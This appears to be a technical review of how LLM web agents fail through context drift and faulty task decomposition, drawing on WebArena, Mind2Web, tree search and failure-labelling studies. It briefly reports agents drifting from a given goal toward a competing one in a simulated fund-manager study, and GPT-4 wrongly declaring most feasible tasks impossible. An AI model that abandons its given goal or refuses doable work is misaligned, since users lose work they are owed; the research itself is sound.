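# Diagnosing context drift and incoherent task decomposition in language-model web agents

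## How web agents work and what the two failures are

A web agent is a language model run by a program that lets it carry out tasks on websites by clicking, typing and moving between pages. The user states the task in ordinary language, such as "find out when I last bought shampoo", "post a question in a forum" or "order a jacket". The agent then acts without further help, sometimes for dozens of steps, and sometimes fails. The log of a failed run contains every click, but the cause of the failure is rarely clear from it.

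In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) propose two failures that a theory of agent planning should help diagnose. In *context drift*, the task guides the agent's actions less and less as the run goes on. In *incoherent task decomposition*, the agent divides the task into steps that would not together complete it.

### The loop and what the model receives

The surrounding program runs the model in a loop. It sends the model the task and a description of the current page, called the *observation*. The model replies with a few lines of reasoning and one action. The program executes the action in a browser, captures the new page, and calls the model again. The run ends when the model issues a stop command, with an answer if the task asks for one, or when the program cuts it off. The ordered record of what the agent observed and did is its *trajectory*.

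Two benchmarks recur in research on these runs. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, along with tools such as a map and 812 tasks. It scores the result with an answer key or a checking program, whatever route the agent took. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, each with the sequence of actions a person took to complete it. The agent works from saved copies of the pages and has to predict the person's next action. Both benchmarks are still current. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) describes WebArena and a harder extension of 532 longer tasks, and *Towards Omni-dimensional GUI Agent Navigation with Masked Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes Mind2Web.

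In WebArena, the observation consists of the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the active tab. That content can be a screenshot, the page's full HTML structure or its *accessibility tree*. The tree keeps only the HTML elements useful for reading or operating the page, each with its role (link, button, text box), text and properties. The program numbers each element so that the model can specify which one to act on. For example, if the tree contains "[1582] Add to Cart", the action "click [1582]" presses that button.

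Between calls, the model retains only what the program puts back into its input, the *context*. In the formal description by Zhou and colleagues, the agent chooses each action based on the task, the current page and all earlier pages and actions. Their baseline agents received only general instructions, two worked examples, the task, the current page and the previous action, without earlier pages or the reasoning from earlier steps. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) write in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* that most approaches choose the next action based on the current observation alone. In Mind2Web's format, the model also receives a list of its previous actions.

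The model also often receives only part of the current page. WebArena can limit the observation to the part of the page that fits in the browser window. The pages in Mind2Web have 1,135 elements on average, too many for the models of the time, so Deng and colleagues had a small language model rank the elements and passed only the top candidates and their neighbours to a larger one. If the small model ranks the line with the delivery date too low, the larger model chooses an action without seeing that line.

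### Why a score does not locate the failure

WebArena scores agents on results. For a task that asks the agent to post a question about needing a car in New York, the checking program finds the newest post and tests whether it is in the right forum and contains the right words. This is fair to an agent that takes an unusual route, but it reduces the whole run to a pass or a fail. Shahnovsky and Dror give the example of an agent that has to list five reviews and finds four. It fails, just as it would if it had never left the home page. A fail can result from a bad plan, a good plan abandoned halfway, or a slip on the last page. A pass can also hide problems, such as a serious mistake from which the agent happened to recover.

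Mind2Web's step-by-step scores show more about where in a task errors occur, since they mark each step at which the agent's prediction differs from the person's action. But the benchmark uses saved pages, so after a wrong prediction the agent still gets the next page the person reached. It never has to continue from its own mistake, which is where one would expect a long run to fail.

### One task, two ways to fail

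Take an invented task, purely as an illustration: *buy a waterproof jacket in size M for less than 80 euros, to arrive by Friday.*

In one run, the agent starts with a sound plan to filter by size and price, check the delivery date, and only then pay. It applies both filters and opens several product pages, which include reviews and rows of recommended items. On the fourteenth step, it follows a recommendation to a better-rated jacket at 95 euros, puts it in the basket and pays. The limit of 80 euros was in the model's input throughout the run but had stopped affecting the agent's choices. This failure is called context drift, in which the original task and its constraints influence the agent's actions less as the run goes on.

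In another run, the agent plans to search for waterproof jackets, sort by price, open the cheapest, put it in the basket, pay, and then check the delivery date. It follows this plan exactly, but the plan has no step for the size and puts the delivery check after payment. The agent never lost track of the task, but its division of the task into subgoals (the intermediate results that a plan sets out to reach) was wrong before the first click. Incoherent task decomposition is a division of a task into subgoals that omits, misorders or contradicts something the task needs. Flawless execution would have prevented the failure in the first run, but it could not help in the second because the plan itself was wrong.

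A real plan of the second kind comes from Shahnovsky and Dror, who built an agent that writes a complete plan before it acts. One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The agent's plan fills in both addresses and presses "Go", but has no step that switches the map from driving to walking. Shahnovsky and Dror suspect that the agent assumed all travel modes would be on view at once. There is a simpler possibility. The planner received only the opening page of the map site, and the menu of travel modes appears one click later, so the agent was dividing up a task on a page it had not yet seen. (The human solution printed beside the plan has a gap of its own: it never switches back to the car for the drive.)

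How an agent decomposes a task affects which of the two failures is more likely. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, a survey by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), describes decomposition as two operations: splitting the goal into subgoals, then finding actions for each subgoal. Some agents do all the splitting first. This keeps the subgoals close to the original task, but one early mistake can make the run fail unless the agent can revise its plan. Other agents set one or two subgoals at a time and adjust them to what the website returns, but over a long trajectory the later subgoals may drift from the goal. The survey bases these claims on the design of the methods and reports no failure counts, so they are best read as predictions.

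An agent of the second type may never write down a plan. If it buys a jacket that arrives on Monday and its reasoning never mentions the Friday deadline, the delivery date may never have been a subgoal, or it may have been one that lost its influence along the way, and both failures can produce the same trajectory.

### Failures that look similar

A *grounding error* occurs when the agent intends the right step but takes the wrong action. For example, it means to choose size M but clicks the M that belongs to a pair of trousers further down the page. The agent can also write the command incorrectly. In an example from Shahnovsky and Dror, the agent's reasoning calls for scrolling down, but the model writes "scroll [direction=down]" when the program accepts only "scroll [down]", so nothing happens. They classify this as a failure to follow the required format, but their prompt lists the command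 as "scroll [direction=down up]", so the model probably copied that notation.

False claims about the page are a separate problem. Suppose the agent reports that the jacket will arrive on Thursday when the page gives no date. Its plan may be sound, it may still be working to the deadline, and every later step can follow sensibly from the false premise.

Agents can also stop too early. In the original WebArena experiments, GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Zhou and colleagues traced this mainly to a prompt instruction that told the model to stop if it believed a task could not be done. When they removed the instruction, GPT-4's overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%. The model and the figures are old, but the cause had nothing to do with planning or memory. The surrounding program can also end a run. Shahnovsky and Dror halted a run after 30 steps, after three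 invalid actions in a row, or when the agent repeated one action more than three times on the same page. Such a halt is only a symptom, since a repeated action may come from a malformed command just as well as from the agent losing track of the task.

### Where the terms come from

Neither name began as a term for a web agent's failure. Shahnovsky and Dror take "context drift" from *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), which studies conversations. In one experiment, a model has to keep to a format (three bullet points, academic tone, 100 to 200 words) while successive messages push it to be chattier. The other tests whether a model playing a customer of a shop or an airline stays true to the customer's goal, so the simulated user is the one that may drift. Neither experiment involves websites.

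Dongre and colleagues also define the term in two different ways. In the first, the model's outputs gradually diverge from what the goal requires. In the second, the conversational state from which the model produces its replies degrades or becomes distorted. They contrast this second sense with "alignment drift", a departure from intended policies or values. A model could drift in the first sense with its conversational state intact, as the agent with the 95-euro jacket did.

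Shahnovsky and Dror cite Koh and colleagues on failed decomposition, but Koh and colleagues write about weak multi-step planning. They describe agents that undo their own earlier actions or go round in loops. In their example, the agent has to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. It adds the first, returns to the home page and never gets to the second. It seems to have lost track of where it was in the task, and nothing suggests that it had divided the task badly. Koh and colleagues' remedy, which lets the agent explore several branches and back out of bad ones, raised success on a related benchmark with visual tasks from 18.9% to 26.4%. That gain does not identify the fault, because backing out lets an agent recover from nearly any kind of wrong step.

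The neighbouring terms are worse entangled:

- *Goal drift*, for Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, is an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They study it where a second goal competes with the first: a simulated fund manager with orders to minimise emissions receives emails and news that favour profit, or the reverse. The agent can drift by what it buys and also by what it fails to sell.
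- *Task drift* and *instruction drift* are names that Dongre and colleagues report from earlier work. Abdelnabi and colleagues used the former in 2024 for losses of the original task that they tried to detect from a model's internal activations. Mehri and colleagues used the latter in 2025 for simulated users whose goals do not stay consistent over a long dialogue.
- *Contextual drift* appears in Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, a position paper on agents that retrieve documents. There it names a problem at the point where retrieved text meets what the model learned in training, as when the model overrides the evidence in front of it.

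These categories overlap. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, cite the findings of Dongre and colleagues as cases of goal drift. Sinha and colleagues define a decomposition error as subgoals that ignore the task's primary constraints. Read loosely, that definition would include much of what others call drift.

From here on, *context drift* has the behavioural sense introduced in the jacket example: over the run, the task and its constraints lose influence on what the agent does, whether or not their text is still in the context. *Goal drift* means that the agent departs from its given goal over time, usually towards a competing one. A constraint missing from the agent's subgoals from the start is a decomposition fault.

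### What an agent can lose

An agent can lose the task in three ways. It can lose the goal and begin comparing tents. It can keep the goal but lose a constraint, as with the 95-euro jacket. Or it can keep both but lose the record of its progress, so that it puts a second jacket in the basket because nothing in its input mentions the first. The agent with the canned fruit also lost its record of progress. Losing that record is not context drift as defined above, though the two can look much the same in a log.

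Which loss is likely depends on what the program puts into the context. Shahnovsky and Dror write that over many steps the original goal "simply falls out of memory". This cannot be literally true for the agents they tested, because the program restates the objective in every prompt. Those prompts lack a record of progress, apart from the last action and whatever the current page reveals. Other agents have the opposite problem. In the trading simulation of Arike and colleagues, the history grew past 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model had to keep following the goal despite everything added after it. Repeating the task might help such an agent, but it would do little for one that has no record of what is already in the basket.

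An agent can also keep pursuing its goal but lose track of a constraint. Some of the models that Menon and colleagues tested recognised when they had to switch back to maximising profit and put all new money into profitable stocks. But they did not sell their old holdings, although their instructions required them to use the whole budget. Menon and colleagues call this goal drift, though it could equally be called the loss of one requirement.

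Sorting real failures in this way is hard. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) defines "state drift" as acting on an outdated or incomplete version of a relevant fact or constraint that is present in the context. This excludes cases where the agent never obtained the information. A language model judged which failures qualified. Two passes agreed fairly well on one dataset, at 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with a judge from a different model family was only 0.37, and people found less drift than the model did.

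Failures are hard to diagnose partly because a fault may surface long after it arises. Sinha and colleagues propose recording the position of the first error in a trajectory. They read an early error as a sign of weak planning or retrieval and a late one as a sign of accumulated drift. This can mislead, as in the example of the jacket without a size. The plan was flawed before the first click, but the flaw may become visible only a dozen steps later, when the checkout page requires a size. Anyone who dates the failure from that point will blame drift instead of the plan. Diagnosis should therefore look for the first consequential error, which is the earliest action, omission or false belief that materially lowers the chance of finishing the task. It should also identify which part of the system produced the error, since the model, the prompt, the filter that shortens the page, the program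 that parses commands and the rules for halting can all cause a run to fail.

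## Web tasks as sequential decisions

The *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is planning research's standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it can only partly see. Shahnovsky and Dror base their theory of web agents on it. In this model, context drift is a fault in how the agent chooses actions, and incoherent task decomposition is a fault in the sequence of subgoals those actions serve.

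### The model

A POMDP for a web task has five parts:

- The *state* is everything about the website and the browser that affects what happens next, including the contents of the basket and the shop's stock records.
- The *actions* are clicking, typing, scrolling, opening an address and stopping with an answer.
- The *transition function* gives the state that follows when the agent takes an action in a given state.
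- The *observation function* gives the part of the state that the agent gets to see.
- The *reward* is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and not on how the site got there.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) divides the state into a persistent part (server data, cookies, browser storage) and a temporary part (page elements, scroll position, open tabs). Scrolling changes only the temporary part, while placing an order changes the persistent part, most of which the agent never sees.

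Shahnovsky and Dror simplify this by treating the page's accessibility tree as the state. But the tree is an observation, so this removes the partial observability that the model is meant to capture. Suppose a shop's product pages do not show the basket. The page for a jacket then has the same tree before and after the agent adds the jacket to the basket, though the right next action differs. An agent that chooses from the tree alone cannot distinguish the two situations. Koh and colleagues keep state and observation separate because the true state can include entries in the site's database.

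What the agent does have is its history: the first observation, then each action and the observation that followed. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the agent's choice as

aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | g, hₜ)

where g is the task, hₜ is the history up to step t, and π is the *policy*, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. In POMDP theory, an ideal agent uses the history to maintain a *belief state*, a probability for every state the site might be in. If it saw the message "added to basket" three pages ago, it is nearly certain that the basket holds a jacket. A language model keeps no such table. Its beliefs about the hidden state have to come from the text in its context, so a program that drops earlier pages also drops the evidence for them. In theory more history can never hurt, because an ideal agent ignores what it does not need, but language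 models fall short of that ideal.

Shahnovsky and Dror describe success as reaching a goal state. That works for placing an order or posting on a forum, but answering a question about travel times doesn't change the website, so success depends on the answer the agent gives when it stops. Koh and colleagues cover both cases by making the reward depend on the state and the action together.

### Where each failure sits

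Context drift is a property of the policy. Take one history h and two tasks, g and g′, that call for different actions at that point. In the jacket example, let g set the limit at 80 euros and g′ at 100, while the agent is looking at the jacket for 95. A sound policy makes "add to basket" unlikely under g and likely under g′. The difference between the two policies is

Δ = ½ Σₐ |π(a | g, h) − π(a | g′, h)|

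Δ is 0 if the task makes no difference to the next action, and 1 if the agent never takes the same action under both tasks. Drift means that Δ shrinks over the run at decisions where the task should still matter. Other decisions don't count, because the same action, such as closing a cookie banner, is right under either task.

One can make the same comparison with the history by changing an earlier observation, such as the delivery date on a page the agent has left, and checking whether the next action changes. If it does not, the agent can no longer apply the Friday deadline, even if it would still repeat the deadline when asked.

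The history usually contains traces of the task, such as a price filter set to 80 euros or reasoning that mentions the limit. If an agent still follows those traces after the original wording has lost its effect, swapping the task while keeping the history would make the drift look worse than it is. Also, because π describes the whole agent, including the surrounding program, Δ falls to 0 both when the model ignores the task and when the program has cut the task from the input.

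Decomposition comes at an earlier point. Huang and colleagues write its two operations as functions (omitting here their symbols for the model and its prompt):

g₀, g₁, …, gₙ = decompose(E, g)

pᵢ = sub-plan(E, gᵢ)

E is the environment, each gᵢ is a subgoal, and pᵢ is the list of actions for it. The second function takes the subgoal, not the task, as input, so a requirement missing from every subgoal cannot be recovered at that stage, however well the agent carries out each one. Many real agents can still recover it because the program also repeats the full task at every step.

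### The classical test of a plan

Planning researchers had a precise test for a bad decomposition long before language models. They described each step by its *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it, and its *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. The standard notation is the *Planning Domain Definition Language* (PDDL), which dates from 1998. For example, the preconditions for paying in a web shop are that the basket holds an item and the shop has a delivery address. The effects are that the shop has an order and the basket is empty.

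To test a plan, one starts from the facts that hold at the outset and applies the effects of each step in turn. The plan is coherent if every step finds its preconditions met by what came before, and if the facts after the last step entail the goal. In symbols, with addᵢ and delᵢ for the facts that step i makes true and false:

sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ − delᵢ) ∪ addᵢ,  preᵢ ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ for every step,  g ⊆ sₙ

The jacket plan without a size can fail in either way. If the shop requires a size at checkout, the plan fails there because a precondition is not met. If the shop preselects size L, every step succeeds but the plan does not achieve the goal. The plan that checks the delivery date after paying also meets all the shop's preconditions, but it fails because none of its steps ensures delivery by Friday.

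The list of facts is hard to get. Huang and colleagues describe LLM+P, in which a language model translates the problem into PDDL and a conventional planning program finds the plan, and a related method in which people check the translation for errors. They also warn that a few mistakes in a symbolic description can make the whole method fail. Shahnovsky and Dror point out that classical planning assumes all states are visible and known in advance. Nobody writes a symbolic description for an ordinary website. A plan for unseen pages can therefore be coherent only relative to assumptions about those pages, and a mistake in the plan may come from those assumptions.

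### The map task

One can apply the test to the previous section's map task, the walk from MIT to Harvard followed by the drive to Boston's airport (the benchmark's answer is 63 minutes). The agent's plan and the human solution both include two presses of "Go", each to request a route. Each request has three preconditions: the right starting point, destination and travel mode.

| Request | What the task needs | Agent's plan | Human run as printed |
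|---|---|---|---|
| First "Go" | MIT to Harvard, on foot | MIT to Harvard, default mode | MIT to Harvard, on foot |
| Second "Go" | Harvard to airport, by car | Harvard to airport, default mode | Harvard to airport, still on foot |

According to Shahnovsky and Dror, the default travel mode is not walking, so the agent's step of noting the walking time has an unmet precondition. If the default is driving, the second half of the plan works.

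In the human run, the second request uses the wrong travel mode. Unless the site resets the mode by itself when the person reverses the directions, the last page shows the time for a walk to the airport. The person may have changed the mode but not recorded the step. A copying error is plausible, since the paper numbers this task 82 beside the plan and 80 elsewhere. Either way, the human run as printed fails the same test that shows the agent's plan to be faulty.

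The agent's plan has another gap. Two of its steps are to "note down" a travel time, but note-taking is not among the actions listed in the agent's prompt. At the next call, the model receives only the task, the plan, the current page and the previous action. Once the driving route has replaced the walking route on the page, nothing in that input contains the walking time, so the agent cannot add the two. In the test's terms, the plan relies on an effect (a remembered number) that none of the available actions produces. The comparison with the human steps does not show this gap because a person remembers the number and needs no step for noting it down.

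The strict test also flags gaps that hardly matter. Neither version includes a step for adding the two times and reporting the sum, but the agent has a general instruction to stop with an answer, and it could well do the addition then. A reader can use a failed check to find a gap, but still has to judge whether that gap would make the agent fail the task.

A faulty plan also does not prove that the plan caused a failed run. The same prompt instructs the agent to follow the plan but "always adapt to new information from observations". An agent that saw the travel-mode menu could have selected walking even if its plan did not mention it. Attributing the failure to the plan would require examining the run itself.

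### Three agent designs and three search algorithms

Shahnovsky and Dror sort web agents into three designs and match each with a classical search algorithm. They argue that this mapping allows a principled diagnosis of failures such as context drift and incoherent task decomposition. The diagnosis depends on whether the designs actually match the algorithms.

Search algorithms explore a tree. Its root is the starting state, each branch is an action, and each node below the root is the state that action leads to. If every page offers five plausible actions and the goal is three actions away, the tree has 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 nodes below the root.

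*Breadth-first search* keeps a queue of nodes. It takes the node at the front, generates all its successors and puts them at the back, so it examines all five states at depth one, then all 25 at depth two, before going deeper. It always finds a shortest solution if one exists, but it has to visit and remember much of the tree. *Depth-first search* follows a single branch downwards. At a dead end, it goes back to the most recent fork and tries the next branch. *Best-first search* scores each node and always continues from the one with the highest score, wherever it is in the tree.

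In the mapping, a step-by-step agent corresponds to breadth-first search. It looks at the current page, weighs the possible next actions, takes one and repeats the process on the new page. A tree-search agent, which tries several actions and can go back, corresponds to best-first search. An agent that writes a full plan in advance corresponds to depth-first search, because it commits to one complete path to the goal. Shahnovsky and Dror knew of no web agent that strictly followed this design, so they built the one that wrote the map plan.

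| Agent | Algorithm in the mapping | What the algorithm does with untried branches | What the agent does with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | Breadth-first | Keeps them all and expands each in turn | Drops them once it has acted |
| Tree search | Best-first | Keeps them, ordered by score | Keeps them, within a budget |
| Full plan in advance | Depth-first | Returns to them after a dead end | Has none to return to |

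Only the tree-search agent fits the search algorithm it is matched with. A breadth-first search of the example tree may visit all 155 nodes, while a step-by-step agent visits three. Shahnovsky and Dror themselves write that step-by-step agents discard the alternatives after each action, but breadth-first search has to keep them. The set of candidate actions is also a conjecture about what happens inside the model, since the agent outputs only one action.

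A fixed plan differs from depth-first search in a similar way. Shahnovsky and Dror say that when the website doesn't match the plan, execution fails or the agent has to replan completely. Depth-first search would instead return to the last fork, which it has stored.

Because of these differences, anyone diagnosing a step-by-step agent by analogy with breadth-first search would expect the wrong failures. The agent can be lost after a single bad click, whereas breadth-first search cannot fail because of one wrong turn, since the right branch is still in the queue. The search's typical problem is that it takes too long.

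Two other labels, *greedy* and *open-loop*, describe these agents better. Dihan and colleagues call step-by-step agents greedy because they take the action that looks best now and keep no alternatives. Only the lack of alternatives always applies, since a model can reason several steps ahead before it picks an action, and with random sampling it does not always pick the one it rates highest. In control engineering, an open-loop controller fixes its actions in advance and does not adjust them to what it measures. A plan that runs to the end whatever the pages show is therefore open-loop, while a step-by-step agent is closed-loop because each new page can change its next action.

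A greedy agent retains no alternatives, while an open-loop agent cannot change course in response to observations. An agent can be closed-loop without being greedy, as a tree-search agent is. The agent that Shahnovsky and Dror built is not open-loop, because it receives the current page at every step, chooses each action afresh and may depart from its plan. It is a step-by-step agent with a plan in its prompt, so comparing it with the ordinary agent tests the effect of adding a plan but cannot show what happens when an agent must follow one.

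In the section that defines the designs, Shahnovsky and Dror use looser wording, calling step-by-step agents "breadth-oriented" and full-plan agents "depth-oriented". These terms are partly accurate, since a step-by-step agent compares options one step ahead and leaves the rest open, while a full-plan agent commits to a long path before it has seen where the path leads. But they don't imply that the agents have the guarantees of breadth-first and depth-first search, which depend on keeping or revisiting untried branches.

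### Tree search on a real website

The tree search of Koh and colleagues from 2024 is the example that Shahnovsky and Dror give for their middle category. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts from the current page with a *frontier*, a list of states it has reached but not yet examined, ordered by score.
2. It takes the state with the highest score from the frontier and has a *value function* estimate how likely that state is to complete the task. It remembers the best state so far.
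3. If the estimate is high enough, or the budget of 20 states is used up, the search ends and the agent goes to the best state.
4. Otherwise the model proposes up to five next actions. The agent carries out each one and adds the resulting states to the frontier, provisionally with the score of the page they came from.
5. The agent returns to the highest-scoring state in the frontier and repeats the procedure, to a depth of at most five actions.

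The value function is itself a language model. It receives the task, screenshots of the run, the previous actions and the page's URL, and classifies the state as a success (1), a failure on the way to success (0.5) or any other failure (0). Koh and colleagues average 20 of these scores. If eight are 1, six are 0.5 and six are 0, the average is (8 + 3) / 20 = 0.55.

Shahnovsky and Dror write that tree-search agents predict the states that would follow each action. Koh and colleagues' agent instead performs the actions on the site and observes the results. To return to an earlier state, it resets the site and replays the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text already typed.

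On WebArena, search raised the success rate of an agent using GPT-4o from 15.0% to 19.2%. Tests on 200 tasks from the related visual benchmark help to explain the gain. The agent completed 24.5% of them without search and 37.0% with the full search. Looking one step ahead at five actions gave 32.0%, so more than half of the improvement came from trying an action and seeing what it did, without deeper planning. Success also depended on the quality of the scores, and fell to 28.5% with a single judgement instead of 20. Using the benchmark's own checking program as the value function raised it to 43.5%, so more than half the tasks remained unsolved within these search limits even with a perfect judge of success.

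Resetting the site undoes an order on a copy of a shop, but not on a real one. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest blocking irreversible actions or simulating them. Dihan and colleagues designed their agent to handle the problem. Before a click, simple rules flag buttons that might change stored data. After the click, the program checks whether the browser sent a request that only fetches data, which is usually harmless, or one that submits or deletes data, which usually is not. If the action changed stored data, the agent discards all earlier states and begins a new tree from the current state. To go back within a tree, it replays its steps in a second browser tab, so that a failed return doesn't affect the main tab, and compares each page with a saved copy.

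With GPT-4o, this agent completed 54.6% of WebArena tasks. This figure doesn't isolate what safer backtracking adds to the older method, because Dihan and colleagues also changed how the agent generates, checks and chooses actions. Their design shows the limit of search on live websites. After an irreversible action, the agent can't return to any earlier state, so like a greedy agent, it can't undo that choice.

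### How errors add up over a run

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any error makes the task fail, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 95% per step, that gives 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% over eight steps and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% over 20. In Shahnovsky and Dror's data, human runs average roughly eight steps and the full-plan agent's runs roughly 20.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round. The number of steps an agent can complete with probability s is

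H = ln(s) / ln(p)

rounded up. For a 50% chance of success, 95% accuracy allows 14 steps and 99% accuracy allows 69. A small gain per step can thus extend a run a great deal. The formula rests on three assumptions: accuracy stays constant, errors are independent, and the agent never corrects itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues use them for illustration and go on to show that real models violate them.

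Web agents sometimes correct their own errors. Duan and colleagues studied 273 runs of a GPT-5 agent on web tasks. Two language models labelled the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agent recovered without help from 66 of 201 errors (32.8%), typically within three steps, though one recovery took 48. If an agent with 95% accuracy per step recovers from a third of its errors, its effective error rate falls from 5% to about 3.4% per step, and its success rate rises to 76% over eight steps and about 50% over 20. This estimate ignores the extra steps that recovery takes.

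An agent can recover from an error and still fail the task. Across 727 web and desktop runs with at least one error, Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Partial recovery brought no visible benefit. However, the groups differ in more than recovery, since a run with one easy error is more likely to count as fully recovered than a run with six hard ones. The runs with no recovery also show that agents sometimes complete a task without correcting any of their errors.

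An agent's ability to recover from an error depends partly on whether the error is visible. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that *intrinsic* self-correction, in which a model reviews its own reasoning without outside feedback, is unreliable and can make answers worse. Websites often provide outside feedback, as when clicking the wrong link opens the wrong page. But buying a jacket that arrives on Monday brings up the same confirmation page as buying the right one, and no error message appears when the agent leaves out a subgoal.

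Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentRewind* that early mistakes spread through both the agent's context and its environment. Taking the wrong jacket out of the basket repairs the environment, but the context may still contain the reasoning that led the agent to choose it. Their method saves the context and environment together and lets the agent return to an earlier point with information from the failed attempt. The agent completed long tasks more often with this method than with the others they tested.

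Errors are not independent, and the kind of dependence determines whether overall success is higher or lower than independent errors would give. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on half of all tasks and gets only 90% of steps right on the rest, perhaps because those sites need a scroll command that it writes incorrectly. Average accuracy is still 95%, but the errors are all in the difficult runs, so overall success goes up. If accuracy instead falls as the run gets longer, as expected under context drift, success goes down sharply.

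| Assumption (first-step or average accuracy 95%) | 8 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, all fatal | 66% | 36% |
| Agent recovers from about a third of errors | 76% | 50% |
| Half of tasks at 100% accuracy, half at 90% | 72% | 56% |
| Accuracy falls by half a percentage point per step | 57% | 13% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues found another form of dependence. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total, so that the task needed no planning. When they inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Versions of the Qwen3 model that reason at length before answering did not show it on this task, so it may matter less for current agents. However, the researchers also report it in agents on a simulated web shop.

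Self-conditioning, in which an agent's earlier errors make further errors more likely, does not affect the chance of a perfect run because it begins only after the first error. If every error is fatal, the run has already failed at that point. Self-conditioning matters for agents that can recover, because it makes them more likely to err again while they still have a mistake to repair.

The calculation also shows why success rates cannot separate the two failures. If q is the probability that the agent's plan is sound, and a faulty plan always fails, overall success is roughly q × pᵗ. An agent with perfect plans and 95% accuracy per step completes about 36% of 20-step tasks, the same rate as an agent that executes every step perfectly but plans soundly only 36% of the time.

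### Which failures each design invites

A step-by-step agent decides each action after seeing the page, so it should make fewer mistakes about pages it has not yet reached. Huang and colleagues predict that it will drift on long runs, and it is also likely to take wrong turns that it cannot undo. The loops that Koh and colleagues describe are weak evidence, because they give examples without counts and loops can occur without drift.

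For agents that plan in advance, the expected failure is a plan that omits a step or is wrong about a later page. The map plan is one example, and Shahnovsky and Dror say that their agent frequently left out essential steps. They also claim that repeating the plan in every prompt helps the agent to "strongly resist context drift", but this is a prediction, since none of their measures isolates drift and both of their agents received the original task again at every step. Repeating a faulty plan could even do harm by keeping the agent on a course that the current page shows to be wrong.

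Their advice on when to use each design also rests largely on argument. They recommend step-by-step agents for changeable sites, such as forums and monitoring dashboards, and advance planning for regular ones, such as shops and content management systems. In their own experiment, however, the planning agent did better on the forum and the step-by-step agent did better on the content management system.

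With a budget of 20 states, tree search can need up to 20 times as many model calls at each step. It should resist drift, because the value function receives the task again with every state it scores, but Koh and colleagues did not test this. Its weakness is its reliance on those scores. If the value function overlooks the Friday deadline, the search can compare many jackets and still choose one that arrives on Monday.

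## What people find when they label failed runs

A success rate does not distinguish a bad plan from a good plan that the agent abandoned, so researchers also read failed runs one by one and label what went wrong. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* for GPT 5.5 on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. They gave the model two kinds of support. The first was a written memory. After every action, the model compared what it had intended with what had happened, then updated its notes on facts, progress and next steps. The second, available for 143 of the tasks, was a short guide with a route through the site and points to check, but no answer. They labelled the failures from their most successful setting, which combined both supports with a limit of 25 actions.

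### From a failed score to a label

The benchmark's checking program first scored every run. Reviewers then examined the failed runs and changed a failure to a success only if the evidence showed that the agent had done the task. They relied first on the state of the website, then on screenshots from before and after each action, the execution record and the final answer. They considered the agent's own notes last and never let them override the other evidence.

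Reviewers' corrections raised the number of successes from 51 to 63 (38.2%). Across all four settings with GPT 5.5, 47 of 468 recorded failures, or one in ten, were actually successes. Typically, the agent had given a correct answer in the wrong format or made a change to the site that the checking program missed. The reviewers did not recheck runs that had passed, so their corrections could only raise the score.

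For each of the 102 remaining failures, the reviewers looked for the first consequential error. Gan and colleagues count an error as consequential only if it materially reduces the chance of finishing within the actions left before the step limit, so a harmless look at the wrong page does not qualify. The reviewers gave each run one main label from a list of 16 and recorded later effects in a note.

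| Label | What the reviewers saw | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll oscillation | Scrolling up and down without finding anything new | 32 |
| Exploration unfinished | The actions ran out before the agent reached the page or state it needed | 13 |
| Premature answer | An answer before the agent had the evidence or confirmation | 13 |
| Invalid action format | A command that the program could not execute | 9 |
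| Incomplete form or edit | A missing entry, save, submission or confirmation | 8 |
| Exact action repetition | The same action again in the same state | 7 |
| Wrong value or entity | A similar but incorrect item, person, date, count or destination | 6 |
| Click without state change | A click that did nothing, with no repair | 4 |
| Search repetition | Repeated or reworded searches that led nowhere | 3 |
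| Unsupported guess | An answer without support from the site | 3 |
| Navigation loop | Moving back and forth between pages without keeping any progress | 2 |
| Other execution error | A valid plan that failed for some other reason in execution | 1 |
| Strict answer mismatch, missing answer field, wrong page or site, completion before stopping | Four further labels, counted together | 1 |

Four of these labels describe repetition (scrolling, repeated actions, repeated searches and navigation loops). Together they cover 44 runs, or 43%.

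The reviewers were looking for causes, but most of the labels describe behaviour. "Scroll oscillation" does not explain why the agent kept scrolling. "Exploration unfinished" cannot identify the earliest error in a run, because reviewers can apply it only after the agent has run out of actions. It is also doubtful that the 13 runs with that label failed because the action limit was too low. With the written memory alone, GPT 5.5 completed 58 tasks with a limit of 15 actions and 57 with a limit of 25, although Gan and colleagues warn against comparing the two limits directly.

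The list has no label for a bad plan. Only "other execution error" mentions a plan, and it applies when the plan was valid. In one run, the agent had to produce a sales report for February. It entered the right dates and stopped without running the report. Its plan may have left out that step, or the agent may have lost track of it. The label "incomplete form or edit" would fit both cases.

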